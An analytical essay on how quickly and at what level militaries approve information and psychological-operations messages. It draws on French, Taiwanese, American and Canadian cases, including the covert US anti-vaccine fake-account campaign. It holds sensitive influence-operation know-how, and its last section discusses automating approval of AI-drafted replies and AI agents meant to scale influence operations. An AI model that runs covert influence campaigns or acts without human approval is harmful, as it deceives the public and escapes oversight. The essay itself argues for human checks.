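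In another respect, the comparison between using force and issuing messages favours the advocates of delegation. It is odd to trust a colonel to destroy a building but not to deny a claim that he did. A mistaken strike kills people, while a commander can correct most mistaken messages. The effects of force also do not always stay local, as the days of unrest after the Baghdad raid showed.

Armies learn more easily from strikes than from messages. After a strike, analysts can usually establish what it destroyed, but Caulk admits that with information the military has "little idea on how to keep score". A superior who delegates approval of messages may therefore struggle to tell a good approver from a lucky one. There is also less training for messages than for strikes. According to Caulk, a public affairs officer needs no course beyond the initial one to become public affairs director of a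 combatant command. Soldiers can use rules of engagement under pressure because they have practised with them, and message approvers would need similar practice.

### What the proposed safeguards would catch

White expects critics to fear that a rogue commander will cause an international incident, and proposes three limits. Colonels would use themes and messages that their superiors had approved in advance. They would work closely with the command's public affairs officer and its lawyer, and they would report regularly to the headquarters above them. Pabon mentions "defined policy constraints" but does not list them.

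Every PSYOP programme already contains approved themes, so White's change is smaller than the rhetoric suggests and mainly makes delegated authority routine. But themes control only the subject of a message, not its accuracy. For example, a false denial of the checkpoint shooting would fit the theme "American troops protect civilians".

The lawyer and the public affairs officer could catch a false denial if they check the records instead of only reading the draft. White promises an answer "in minutes, not weeks", but checking the records is more likely to take an hour or two, which would still be much faster than a day. Reports to a higher headquarters come after release, so they cannot stop the first bad message, but they let a superior correct it and withdraw the commander's authority before a second goes out.

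None of these limits accounts for facts that only the superior knows. For example, a colonel who has not been told about a negotiation could unknowingly disrupt it. The superior would have to send information down as well as receive it, for instance as a short daily list of subjects that are temporarily off limits. The list need not give the reasons, which may be secret.

### Governments that already reply quickly

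France's foreign ministry answers hostile posts through French Response, a mostly English-language account that it opened on X in September 2025 and later extended to TikTok. The armed forces ministry runs France's offensive information operations separately, so the account resembles public affairs more than PSYOP. US secretary of state Marco Rubio had blamed France's recognition of Palestine for the collapse of hostage talks in Gaza, and the account's first post was a timeline showing that the talks had collapsed earlier (Rose, 2026, *France's viral plan to take on Trump with pithy social media blitz*). Many of its later posts have used mockery.

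A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima describes the team as career diplomats, former journalists and online community managers who already worked in the ministry's press directorate. Marie-Doha Besancenot, an adviser to the foreign minister who previously led public diplomacy at NATO, helps supervise them. It is unclear who approves each post, but the writers work in the same ministry as the minister's adviser, which probably explains much of their speed. White and Pabon would instead gain speed by moving approval further from the politicians.

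When French authorities raided X's offices, the platform's owner, Elon Musk, called the raid a political attack, and French Response answered two hours later with a joke about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A ministry spokesman, Pascal Confavreux, told Rose that the account can be "extremely fast", but the article gives the timing of only this one reply, which is not enough to show how quickly the account usually responds.

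The French foreign ministry also delegates, replying first through its embassies, as its communications director, Emmanuel Lebrun-Damiens, told a parliamentary hearing in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2026). Embassies are often the most effective way to counter a story aimed at one country's public. Each has a group under the ambassador that sets priorities for this work. An ambassador knows both the local audience and the state of relations with the host government, whereas a brigade commander is likely to know only the audience.

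The account gets attention. Its most viewed post answered Musk's question about why the British government was "so fascist" with a photograph of Musk making what many people took for a Nazi salute. To Vima reports that the post received 8.3 million views and helped to raise the number of followers from roughly 12,000 to more than 185,000. The ministry gave the Journal a figure of about 35 million views a month, while *France's 'French Response' uses memes and sarcasm to fight disinformation on X* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports about 15 million impressions a week, or some 65 million a month. The two figures may cover different periods, and neither measures whether anyone changed their mind. Lebrun-Damiens told the deputies that some accounts had withdrawn posts after a French reply, which is closer to evidence of an effect, but he did not say how many.

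Critics worry more about the tone than the speed. Ruslan Trad, a security researcher at the Digital Forensic Research Lab, warned in The Local's *The French diplomatic account trolling Russia and the US online* that audiences may stop seeing a difference between democratic institutions and the trolls they imitate. The Musk photograph did not correct any fact. François Godement of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, liked the posts but told The Irish Times in *French diplomats try out a new social media strategy* (2026) that the ministry has "to manage it carefully".

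*C'est à l'Etat d'investir des plateformes Web saines* (Hénin and Berjon, 2026) objects to the choice of X as a platform. It argues that Musk could make the government's account invisible to users whenever he liked, so a government that depends on X has a tactic but no strategy. A military that planned to reply quickly on X would have the same problem.

In *Recours à des influenceurs dans le cadre de la cellule « French Response »*, from June 2026, the opposition deputy Bastien Lachaud cited press reports to complain that the team sends material and suggested reactions to friendly influencers, some of whom also attack his party, La France insoumise. Lachaud has an obvious interest in the matter, but the question of control is fair. Once an outsider posts a reply that officials suggested, readers cannot see where it came from and the ministry cannot easily retract it.

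In *French Response*, another deputy, Guiniot (2025), asked how much of the work was automatic, since the ministry had indicated at the launch that some of it would be. Lebrun-Damiens said in May that the ministry uses artificial intelligence mainly to monitor and detect attacks. In October 2026 the French prime minister's office opened a more sober account for claims about its own policies. According to LCP's *Soyons précis* (2026), the account is meant for replying to factual errors that "can be objectively established".

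In Taiwan, each ministry must answer rumours about its own business, under a rule that Audrey Tang described in many interviews while digital minister. The answer must have about 200 characters of text and two pictures, and is due within one or two hours, depending on the account. In February 2020, a rumour that mask production would use up the raw material for toilet paper set off panic buying. The premier posted a cartoon of himself wiggling his backside, with a caption saying roughly that everybody has only one, and a table showing that the two products use different materials. Tang credits the cartoon with ending the panic within days, though the shops had also been restocking.

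Taiwan's arrangement lets officials who already have the relevant facts decide. It also treats a late response as a failure in itself, whereas reviewers in a long approval chain rarely have to answer for delays. But Taiwan's responses are open statements by a government, mostly to its own citizens in their own language, and a foreign army lacks most of those advantages.

The US Air Force wrote its judgment down in advance. Around 2009 its public affairs agency drew up a one-page flowchart for replying to blog posts. The user first asks whether the post is positive. If it is, the user may agree with it publicly or leave it alone. If it is negative, the chart has four further questions:

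- Does the site exist to degrade others? If so, watch it, do not reply, and tell headquarters.
- Is the post a rant, a joke or satire? If so, only watch it.
- Does it contain factual errors? If so, reply with the correct facts.
- Did a bad experience prompt it? If so, try to put the matter right.

Anyone who replies must disclose their connection to the Air Force, cite sources, keep a respectful tone and take the time to write a good answer. A public affairs officer can work through the chart in a few minutes because someone senior has already settled the policy. The chart would rule out most of the jokes on French Response, which often target people the chart advises leaving alone. Its rule favouring silence on hostile sites is more dated, since the 2015 public affairs manual no longer favours silence. The chart also has no questions about intelligence, diplomacy or who else might read the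 answer, so it suits simple corrections better than replies meant to persuade.

### Matching the response to the approver

A commander could extend the flowchart's method to more dangerous messages by asking, for each possible response, how sure the unit is of the facts, whether the message openly names its sender, who will see it, and whether the unit can take it back.

Army Times describes a false claim that can serve as a test case. In June 2018, four American Stryker armoured vehicles collided in Lithuania when the first one braked too hard for an obstacle. Soon afterwards, a blog imitating a popular Lithuanian news outlet claimed that the Americans had killed a local child, and showed a doctored picture of a corpse and a crushed bicycle. The approval levels below are suggestions and do not come from any manual.

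| Response | Truth | Attribution | Audience | Reversibility | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the unit's own footage of the collision | Strong if the recording is complete | Open | Anyone | Nobody can recall footage, or any secret it reveals | Local commander, after an intelligence check |
| Official reply confirming the collision and denying a death | Strong once police and medics confirm it | Open | Anyone, including Americans | The unit can correct it, at some cost to its credibility | Local commander or public affairs officer |
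| Attributed video for Lithuanians living near the exercise | Facts sound, but selected to persuade | Open | Chosen group, though others will see it | The unit can stop it, but impressions may last | Corps commander or information colonel, within an approved series and with the embassy's agreement |
| Unattributed posts that appear to come from Lithuanians | Facts may be sound, but the apparent source is false | Hidden | Citizens of an ally | Exposure is permanent and taints later denials | Secretary of defense, with no delegation |

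The official reply is the easiest to delegate. The unit knows the collision happened, and a few calls to the police and local hospitals should establish whether anyone was hurt. A local officer is also less likely than someone in Germany or Washington to make the mistake of denying the whole hostile story, including the real collision.

Footage is more convincing but harder to take back once released. If the recording shows only an ordinary road and the backs of four vehicles, the local commander can release it. If it comes from a drone or shows classified equipment, the decision should go to whoever is responsible for protecting that source or equipment. A higher headquarters could save time by listing beforehand which kinds of recording need no further clearance.

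The video's risk comes more from its audience than from its facts. The Lithuanian government may prefer to speak to its own citizens, and Lithuanian police would probably be more credible than an American soldier, as the embassy would know. Under Pabon's proposal, a corps could approve such a video without the regional headquarters' approval, which seems reasonable as long as the ambassador must still agree.

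Even if every sentence in the unattributed posts were true, they could do lasting damage because they mislead readers about who wrote them. If reporters exposed the posts, Lithuanians would have good reason to doubt the official reply too. The local commander would be slightly more persuasive, while an ally and the whole American government would bear the risk. For this reason alone, the decision belongs with someone who answers for both.

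Any of the four responses should require approval from one level higher if the facts are in doubt. On the evening of the collision, before anyone has spoken to the hospitals, even the official reply might have to include only what the unit knows.

### When speed is worth the extra mistakes

Local approval is faster and probably lets more mistakes through. Suppose that central approval takes 24 hours and passes one bad message in 200, while local approval takes 2 hours and passes one in 50. With a half-life of 6 hours, the local reply comes before 79.4% of the views and the central one before 6.3%. Delegation gains about 73 percentage points of audience and adds 1.5 percentage points of bad messages. Dividing the first by the second gives the break-even:

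(0.794 − 0.063) ÷ (0.020 − 0.005) ≈ 49

Delegation is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from a bad message is less than about 49 times the benefit of a good, fully timely reply (about 48 times if bad messages bring no benefit). With delegation, a headquarters that released 200 messages a year would let through four bad ones instead of one.

These inputs are invented, and the answer moves a good deal when they change.

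| Change to the example | Break-even cost of a bad message |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Central approval takes 8 hours | 26 |
| Half-life of 24 hours | 30 |
| Half-life of 79.5 minutes | 23 |
| Local approval passes 1 bad message in 20 | 16 |
| Local approval passes 1 bad message in 100 | 146 |

The error rate of local approvers matters most in this table, so training and a proper check of the records are worth more than saving another half hour. Faster central review weakens the case for delegation. If Peraton's eight-hour timetable worked, the break-even would fall by almost half. A very short half-life also weakens the case, because even a local reply would come too late for most viewers.

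A mistake in an official reply about a road accident is embarrassing, but the unit can correct it the same day, so the harm is very unlikely to reach 49 times the benefit. The harm from an exposed covert campaign could easily be greater than that, as the Philippine and Canadian cases in the next section suggest.

As a compromise between local and central approval, a local commander could send each draft to superiors and release it after an hour unless one of them objected. Including that hour, the reply would go out after 3 hours, with 71% of the views still to come. If superiors caught half of the local mistakes, this arrangement would be better than immediate release when the harm from a bad message exceeded about 9 times the value of a timely reply, and better than full central approval until the harm reached about 129 times that value. On these figures, it might suit most openly attributed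 messages to foreign audiences. It would only work if someone at the higher headquarters were awake and reading the drafts, and if superiors did not routinely object to those they had no time to consider.

The calculation leaves out good messages that are never sent, because it assumes that central reviewers eventually approve them all. Pabon's fictional commander never got an answer he could use, and a real staff that expects a refusal may stop writing drafts. Losing these messages is a drawback of central approval that a log of approval times would not show.

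## Two campaigns that went ahead despite objections or without approval

The error rates in that calculation are invented, and real ones would be hard to collect. But two cases from 2020 show how a harmful campaign can go ahead. The US military ran a secret campaign against Chinese vaccines over the objections of American diplomats. In Canada, a military headquarters issued a plan to influence Canadians without asking anyone above it for approval.

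### The American campaign against Chinese vaccines

The American campaign began as a response to claims by Chinese officials. In March 2020, they suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought Covid-19 to Wuhan and that the virus might have come from a US Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. China was also sending masks and ventilators to poorer countries and promising them its vaccines, and American commanders feared that this would draw South-East Asia closer to China.

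Most of what the public knows about the American reply comes from Reuters' June 2024 report *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*. Its reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors, analysts and researchers. Many spoke anonymously, but a senior defence official confirmed that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in the developing world.

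Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, had cleared the way in 2019 by signing a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat and let commanders bypass the State Department when running psychological operations against them. Three former Pentagon officials told Reuters that the military previously needed embassy approval to run such operations in a country in peacetime, and that this often kept commanders from responding quickly to Beijing. Also in 2019, Congress explicitly authorised clandestine military influence operations outside war zones, with reporting duties attached.

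General Jonathan Braga, who commanded American special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors in Washington to let him tell the region where the virus had come from and raise doubts about Chinese vaccines, which were still in testing. At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected in video calls with the Pentagon, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear or anger. One diplomat recalled asking, "Is it worth the risk?" Relations with the Philippines were already fragile because President Rodrigo Duterte had threatened to cancel an agreement covering American troops there.

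These objections might have stopped the campaign under the old rule. Esper's order let the diplomats object but not block it, and it went ahead. Reuters does not name the official who gave final approval.

Soldiers and contractors ran the Philippine operation from the military's psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of it, almost all created in the summer of 2020. The people behind the accounts posed as Filipinos. A typical post from July said in Tagalog that the virus and the vaccine both came from China and that readers should not trust China. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, then started its own version for Muslim audiences. Its posts suggested that the vaccine contained pork gelatin, which the manufacturer, Sinovac, denied. X traced more than 150 accounts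 to Central Command and its contractors.

Esper's order removed a check that commanders found slow, but this campaign did not depend on speed. Most of the accounts were created several months after the Chinese accusations. By then, the original posts would have lost nearly all their audience on any half-life discussed above. Sinovac's vaccine did not reach the Philippines until March 2021. A few more weeks of argument with the diplomats would have done the campaign very little harm.

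Facebook objected next. In the summer of 2020, its executives told the Pentagon that their staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts, and that the accounts broke the company's rules on false identities and Covid misinformation. The military replied that it used many of the accounts for counterterrorism, asked Facebook to leave them up, and promised to stop spreading Covid propaganda. Facebook let some accounts stay, and the campaign continued.

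Shortly after President Biden's inauguration in January 2021, Facebook officials took their complaint to the National Security Council. By spring, the council had ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messaging. Reuters still found anti-vaccine posts through April and other deceptive messages about Covid into the summer, and could not determine why the messaging had not stopped immediately. The campaign had run for about a year before the order, and for more than half a year after Facebook's first warning.

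### What the Pentagon changed afterwards

The senior defence official told Reuters that the complaints led to an internal review in late 2021. Besides the vaccine campaign, the review found other social and political messages that were "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. In August 2022 researchers at Stanford University and the analysis company Graphika published a report on well over 100 accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed, and the Pentagon's review grew. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) recalls that Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, reportedly told commands to examine their online influence work. DiResta, who helped write the 2022 report, says officials worried that fake personas could damage American credibility even when the information was true.

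According to a person with direct knowledge of the review, it criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. It also faulted military leaders for not controlling their contractors closely enough. Facebook had complained to the White House because its staff were able to recognise the accounts, so fixing only the poor concealment could make the next campaign harder to stop.

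The Pentagon later withdrew the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and the policy restricts PSYOP aimed at whole populations. Commanders may still not need the ambassador's agreement, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do because the original order was secret.

The military's online campaigns continued. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to keep providing clandestine influence services. DiResta has since traced seven news-style websites that the company advertises, in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Russian and Spanish. Posts from their main accounts on X drew more than 67 million views, apparently through paid advertising instead of fake people. An audit of 42 articles from the Latin American site found only one major factual error, but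 the selection and framing were consistently hostile to China. The methods appear to have changed, but DiResta could not establish who approves the material.

### How much harm it did

The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts, what effect the campaign had on vaccination, or whether any Filipinos died because the posts had dissuaded them from getting vaccinated.

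In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million, and Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. The campaign may have contributed to the low vaccination rate, but these figures do not show that it did. Many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016, and many distrusted China over the dispute in the South China Sea. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of medicine at Georgetown University, told Reuters that American purchases had taken most of the vaccine supply off the world market.

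There is little evidence of a benefit either. The accounts in the 2022 report, which mostly addressed the Middle East and Central Asia, had almost no engagement. If the Philippine accounts did no better, they probably persuaded few people, and the United States was still harmed when reporters exposed them. Under the break-even calculation in the previous section, such a small benefit would hardly justify even a modest risk.

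### The Canadian plan of April 2020

The Canadian Joint Operations Command runs Canada's military operations at home and abroad. In April 2020 it was directing Operation Laser, in which soldiers helped civil authorities during the pandemic, for example in care homes. On 8 April, five days after the main order, the command added an annex on information operations.

The fullest account is *The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence 2015-2021* (Boudreau, 2022). Boudreau, a fellow of the Canadian Global Affairs Institute, is a severe critic of the military's wider attempt to reform its communications, but draws heavily on the military's own documents and reviews.

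The annex's aims were to deter Canadians from civil disobedience, maintain civil order and reinforce compliance with measures against the virus. Units were to reduce the effects of false information whatever its source or purpose, although nobody had asked the military to do this. PSYOP would support public affairs and the messages of other departments. Boudreau thought the annex read like a standard template for Afghanistan. It called for "village assessments", treated religious leaders as a key audience, and required units to have vehicle-mounted loudspeakers and portable radio stations ready. The army later found that it had no licences to operate those radios in Canada.

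VICE's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Salivating Over a Canadian Military Psy-Op Report*, by a reporter who saw the plan, describes it as less sinister than many people would assume. The planners expected lockdowns to make people anxious and irrational, and wanted to encourage a "rational fact-based response". But they intended to use methods developed for foreign audiences on the citizens the military serves.

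The command's leaders believed they could decide this themselves. Rear Admiral Brian Santarpia, the chief of staff, told the Ottawa Citizen that he saw no requirement to check such orders with a higher headquarters before releasing them. He and his colleagues considered information operations the responsibility of the operational command. They relied on a 2018 policy on joint information operations and on the Crown prerogative, the government's legal basis for using the military at home.

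They also wanted practice. Santarpia called the operation "a learning opportunity for all of us", and Colonel Chris Henderson, who headed the section responsible, said he was excited to try out the doctrine at home.

### How the Canadian plan was stopped

Senior public affairs staff heard about the annex in mid-April and warned leaders at National Defence Headquarters, but the command had already sent it out. General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, learned of it on 19 April and ordered a halt the next day, 12 days after the annex was released. The command withdrew the annex "administratively" and formally cancelled it ten days later. Some senior officers at the headquarters did not learn of the annex until June.

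On 7 July Vance gave a broader order that the armed forces not conduct information operations during domestic operations or against domestic audiences, except when authorised to defend Canada against an armed adversary. He gave it orally at a meeting and apparently never signed a written version. Written guidance followed on 12 November, when Vance and the deputy minister, Jody Thomas, assigned 74 tasks to 13 offices.

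Another incident that September showed how poorly prepared some units were. Reservists in Nova Scotia who were practising an influence campaign wrote a fake letter from provincial officials warning of wolves on the loose. A soldier who thought it was real sent his spouse a photograph of it, which spread online until local officials had to deny the warning. Because this was a training exercise and nobody meant to release the letter, it did not clearly break Vance's order. But investigators found that more than two thirds of the group had no training in this work, and that the unit had no standard procedure for producing PSYOP material.

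*L’heure de la Glasnost a-t-elle sonné ?* (Nadeau, 2021), a paper by a major at the Canadian Forces College, reports that the army's commander suspended all influence activities in Canada in October. Nadeau points out that the November guidance contradicts itself, because it denied that the forces conduct influence activities in Canada but accepted that some of these activities support domestic operations. Nadeau thinks a complete ban makes little sense, because PSYOP specialists can usefully pass on a civilian agency's safety information after a disaster. A soldier following the guidance would need to know whether this was still allowed.

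### The soldiers who objected

The same pandemic operation included a team in Toronto that collected information from Canadians' social media accounts. Such collection was already sensitive. On 12 March 2020, four weeks before the annex, a committee of parliamentarians had published a special report on how the military gathers and uses information about Canadian citizens (NSICOP, 2020).

In July, soldiers from the Toronto headquarters told the Ottawa Citizen that they doubted the work was legal. An internal review later found that the joint command and two subordinate groups had unknowingly broken some of the rules on intelligence. The soldiers had been given the work without notice, and most did it from home. They lacked access to the relevant policies and did not know how those policies applied to their work. Some of what they reported on, including the Black Lives Matter movement, was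 hard to connect with the mission.

In May 2026, CBC News' *Military reprimanded soldiers who raised concerns about monitoring Canadians online during COVID-19* reported that the military had reprimanded some soldiers who questioned the monitoring order. Soldiers who expect a reprimand may keep quiet or go straight to reporters, and superiors who rely on them to report problems would then hear nothing. Late in 2026, Global News' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military’s online intelligence activities* reported that a review agency still saw privacy risks in this kind of collection.

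### What the Gosselin report found

In December 2020 Vance gave Daniel Gosselin, a retired major-general, three weeks to find out how the annex came to be issued. Gosselin found no evidence that anyone had carried out unsanctioned activities. But CBC reported in a June 2021 headline that the military's campaign had continued after Vance shut it down. The two accounts may refer to different activities, so it is uncertain how much of the plan was carried out.

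Gosselin concluded that the command had interpreted the 2018 policy loosely and the Crown prerogative liberally, and had assumed powers it did not have. He described a "palpable, dismissive attitude" towards advice from National Defence Headquarters. According to VICE, he also rejected the idea that a few enthusiastic officers were responsible, because people at many levels of the command shared their outlook.

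Boudreau disagrees with Gosselin about the policy, which required the armed forces to use information in all their activities and operations and even allowed them to coerce approved targets in support of government objectives. On his reading, the command was wrong to issue the annex but was following a badly written policy. The military would then have needed to write better limits, rather than mainly enforce the existing ones, as Gosselin's view implies. Either way, a policy that two experienced readers interpret so differently is a poor guide for a busy headquarters. The military's leaders promised a revised version by the end of 2021, but it had not appeared by February 2022.

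In the paper *From Enabler to Enabled*, largely written before the pandemic in October 2019, Archambault (2020) warned that the joint command had the resources to run information operations but was too low in the hierarchy to see all their consequences for diplomacy and trade. The office meant to coordinate these operations from above had only a colonel, five other officers and a contractor. So small a team would have struggled to supervise the command, which did not think it needed supervision.

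The plan harmed the military, though it may have had little other effect. The officers had wanted to counter false beliefs about the pandemic, but when details of Gosselin's report became public in September 2021, groups that believed in a government conspiracy about Covid-19 used them as proof. Maxime Bernier, a politician popular with those groups, asked, "Can we trust ANY of our institutions?" VICE does not show how many people changed their minds.

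### Too much delegation, or a missing check?

Neither case clearly shows a junior officer misusing delegated power. In the American one, a general made the request, a secretary of defense had changed the rules, and a central facility ran the accounts. The colonels and corps commanders to whom White and Pabon would give more authority have no role in Reuters' account. The case is therefore mainly evidence against removing an outside check on the military. The diplomats were asking about harms that the officers had set aside, and one senior officer involved told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

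This also exposes a weakness in the approval levels suggested for the Lithuanian example. Requiring the secretary of defense to approve unattributed posts would not have been enough here, because a secretary had already removed the diplomats' power to refuse. Such campaigns should also need the agreement of somebody outside the department. That would sometimes block or delay a good campaign, as the former Pentagon officials complained. But a covert campaign usually takes weeks to set up, so waiting for approval would harm it less than it would harm an open denial of a false story. Local commanders could still release those denials themselves.

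The Canadian case is closer to a test of delegation because a subordinate headquarters acted on its own view of its powers. In a draft concept, the same command complained that the armed forces were uncomfortable delegating authority for information operations outside conflict, and proposed obtaining authority before it was needed. Boudreau called this proposal "an astonishing and likely illegal practice". Pabon asks for something similar for American corps, but only for foreign audiences.

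Asking Vance first would have delayed the command very little. The command issued the annex five days after the main order, and Vance stopped it one day after he heard of it. If the command had sent him the draft and waited a day for objections, he would probably have stopped it before release. Getting information to him and turning his decision into a clear rule took longer than the decision itself.

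| Interval | American campaign | Canadian plan |
|---|---|---|
| From launch to an order to stop | About a year | 12 days |
| From that order to the end of the activity | Up to several months | At least 10 days until formal cancellation |
| From that order to a written change in the rules | Between about six months and three years | Nearly seven months |

The Canadian figures date from 8 and 20 April 2020. The American figures are approximate because Reuters gives only seasons for most of the events and does not date the partial withdrawal of Esper's order. Slow changes to the rules matter because other units may act on the old rules in the meantime. Boudreau thinks that writing down the aims and responsibilities would have saved time in the Canadian case, because people would have had a shared understanding of them. The Canadian reformers had thought that a commander's spoken intent was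 faster than written direction.

Two cases also cannot show how often delegation goes wrong. Suppose commanders make 1,000 delegated decisions and 10 go badly. If reporters uncover half of the bad decisions but only one in 500 of the others, the public will hear of about seven decisions, five of them bad. The failure rate would appear to be about 71% instead of 1%. The number of scandals is not a reliable count of failures either, because some failures stay secret. A military could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of its approved messages, including those that attracted no complaint.

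### Signs that oversight is failing

Superiors could have noticed several problems before or during both campaigns:

- **Wartime rules in peacetime.** Esper's order treated competition as if it were combat, and the Canadian planners seem to have borrowed from Afghanistan.
- **An aim that keeps growing.** The Americans moved from the origin of the virus to the safety of vaccines, and then to pork. The Canadians went from helping care homes to preventing civil disobedience.
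- **Objections with no effect on the plan.** American diplomats and Facebook both warned the Pentagon. Canadian public affairs staff raised the alarm only after the annex had gone out, because nobody had consulted them.
- **News from the wrong people.** The White House learned of the American campaign from Facebook, and Vance heard of the annex from his own staff instead of the command that wrote it.
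- **Orders that take effect slowly.** American posts continued after the White House told the military to stop, and the Canadian command withdrew its annex in two steps.
- **Weak control of the people doing the work.** American leaders did not supervise their contractors closely enough, while Canadian soldiers took on unfamiliar tasks without the relevant rules.

The first three signs are the most useful because a reviewer can look for them in a draft, before anyone releases a message. None proves that a plan is bad, since diplomats sometimes object to good campaigns and a legitimate aim can change as events do. But when a draft shows two or three of these signs and nothing urgent depends on it, a superior has good reason to hold it for a day and ask someone outside the planning team to read it.

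## Deciding which steps of a reply to automate

A headquarters can automate some steps of a reply and leave others to people. In the checkpoint case, the steps are detecting the story, judging whether an organised group is spreading it, deciding whether to answer, drafting the answer, approving it, posting it and assessing its effect. Depending on which steps the headquarters automates, software might only save typing, or it might remove a superior's chance to hold a doubtful draft for a day. A superior can do that only if a person sees the draft before release.

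### What software can do at each step

Commercial products already cover most of the steps in a reply. Two Six Technologies sells a platform called Sentr that collects posts, identifies the stories in them, drafts a counter-message, distributes it and tracks the result. In *Winning the information war is as much about ideas and perception* (2026), an article the company sponsored in Breaking Defense, its associate director for Europe, Bobby Muscara, claims that customers have cut their response time by 85%. Muscara doesn't name any customers or say how long they took before, so the cut could be from a day to under four hours or from two hours to 18 minutes.

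For detection, a Sentr user can ask which narratives Russia has pushed in Lithuania over the past week and get an answer with links to the original posts. The links make checking easier, though the summary can still misdescribe a real post. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, quotes a more sceptical user, the Army intelligence adviser Paul Damchik, who thinks AI has proved effective at recognising targets. But he says automated analysis "doesn't exist today", though he was speaking about intelligence work in general. If he is right, software may find the checkpoint post within minutes, but an analyst must still work out who is behind it and why.

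Judging coordination is harder because people who are angry about the same event share hashtags and post at the same times even without coordinating. Many programs look for those two patterns, and *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares its own method with detection based on each. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) treats accounts with extremely similar activity as coordinated, but warns that its data cannot establish whether they are authentic.

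A detector may also make more mistakes about one political side than another. *TeleTwin* (2026), a test bed modelled on Telegram discussion of a crisis, checks for this by setting each detector to find 80% of the campaign channels and comparing how many ordinary channels of each perspective it wrongly flags. The researchers reason that a detector with a large gap between perspectives would be "learning politics rather than coordination". A headquarters could reasonably demand the same comparison from a vendor, because wrongly treating one community as hostile could do more damage than the original story.

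Software can also recommend not replying. Sentr tracks a story's volume and engagement, and Muscara says that telling a commander to do nothing can be valuable. This fits the earlier evidence that a very late correction may revive a stale post. But view counts do not show whether the ambassador is negotiating or whether the people behind the post want a reply.

Drafting is the step language models do most readily. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) treats generative AI as a way to do existing work faster and on a larger scale, and lists invented output among the technology's risks. Canada's defence research agency, DRDC (2024), examined similar tools for writing and scheduling public affairs posts.

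The best-documented comparison for automating approval comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run an automatic check on each command instead of asking the user to approve it (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A similar program could compare a draft reply with cleared facts and a list of forbidden subjects. It would catch a reply that named a secret unit if the unit was on the list, but it would miss a problem nobody had thought to list.

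| Step | Typical error | Cost | Can the headquarters undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Missing the story, or raising a false alarm | Lost hours, or an analyst's wasted time | Yes, until the story has spread |
| Judging coordination | Taking angry residents for hostile agents | Small internally, serious if a reply repeats the accusation | Yes before release, hardly afterwards |
| Deciding whether to answer | Answering a story that few people had seen, or ignoring a damaging one | Extra attention for the story, or no rebuttal | It can still answer late, but cannot take attention away |
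| Drafting | Inventing a fact, or choosing an insulting word | A reviewer's time | Yes |
| Approving | Passing a false denial | Lost credibility | Only with a public correction |
| Posting | Replying under the wrong post, or hundreds of times | Embarrassment and confusion | It can delete the replies, but readers may keep copies |
| Assessing | Mistaking views for persuasion | Poor choices about later replies | Yes, if somebody re-examines the data |

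Detection and drafting are the best candidates for automation, because a person can still catch a mistake before the public sees it. Posting is mostly mechanical once somebody has approved the reply. The case for keeping a person is strongest for deciding whether to reply and for approving the reply, where mistakes have serious consequences and the right decision often depends on facts that are not in the software's data. Automating assessment needs some care, because a program that learns from view counts may come to favour replies that provoke people.

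### The case for replying by machine

The most ambitious public request for automation comes from US Special Operations Command. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* describes a 2025 list of technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. For psychological operations, it wanted AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human instruction) to "increase the scale of influence operations". The software would collect posts, analyse the situation and respond with messages that suited the command's objectives. The command justified the request by saying that the information environment "moves too fast" for service members to engage an audience online.

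The half-life calculation only partly supports this argument. With a six-hour half-life, cutting the delay from a day to two hours lets the reply reach about 73 percentage points more of the audience, and an instant machine reply would add at most another 21. Most of the benefit therefore comes from shortening the queue, which a headquarters can do while keeping a human approver. The argument for removing the approver is stronger when posts are very short-lived or too numerous for people to answer.

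The request also goes well beyond answering hostile stories. The command wanted software that could "suppress dissenting arguments". If people tried to discredit the command's messages, the software was also meant to use information about them to write messages aimed at them. Some of those people might be hostile agents, but others might be reporters or residents who had noticed a mistake.

Another argument is that adversaries already use AI. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Officials have since described the threat in more urgent terms. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that in August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining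 leaders' confidence in digital information. An unnamed counter-intelligence official told the same outlet that "AI has made deception scalable". Breaking Defense quotes Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, warning of convincing disinformation at scale. The same article cites researchers who found more than 100 TikTok accounts impersonating American service members, with over 3 million views.

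These warnings make a good case for faster detection, but they do not show that a military must post as many messages as its opponents do. A thousand AI-written versions of the checkpoint story all depend on one false claim, so the same patrol records can answer them all. Bradley himself stressed exposing hostile behaviour through "early credible illumination", which depends more on evidence than on the number of posts. If people already doubt what they see online, thousands of machine-written official replies might add to the doubt.

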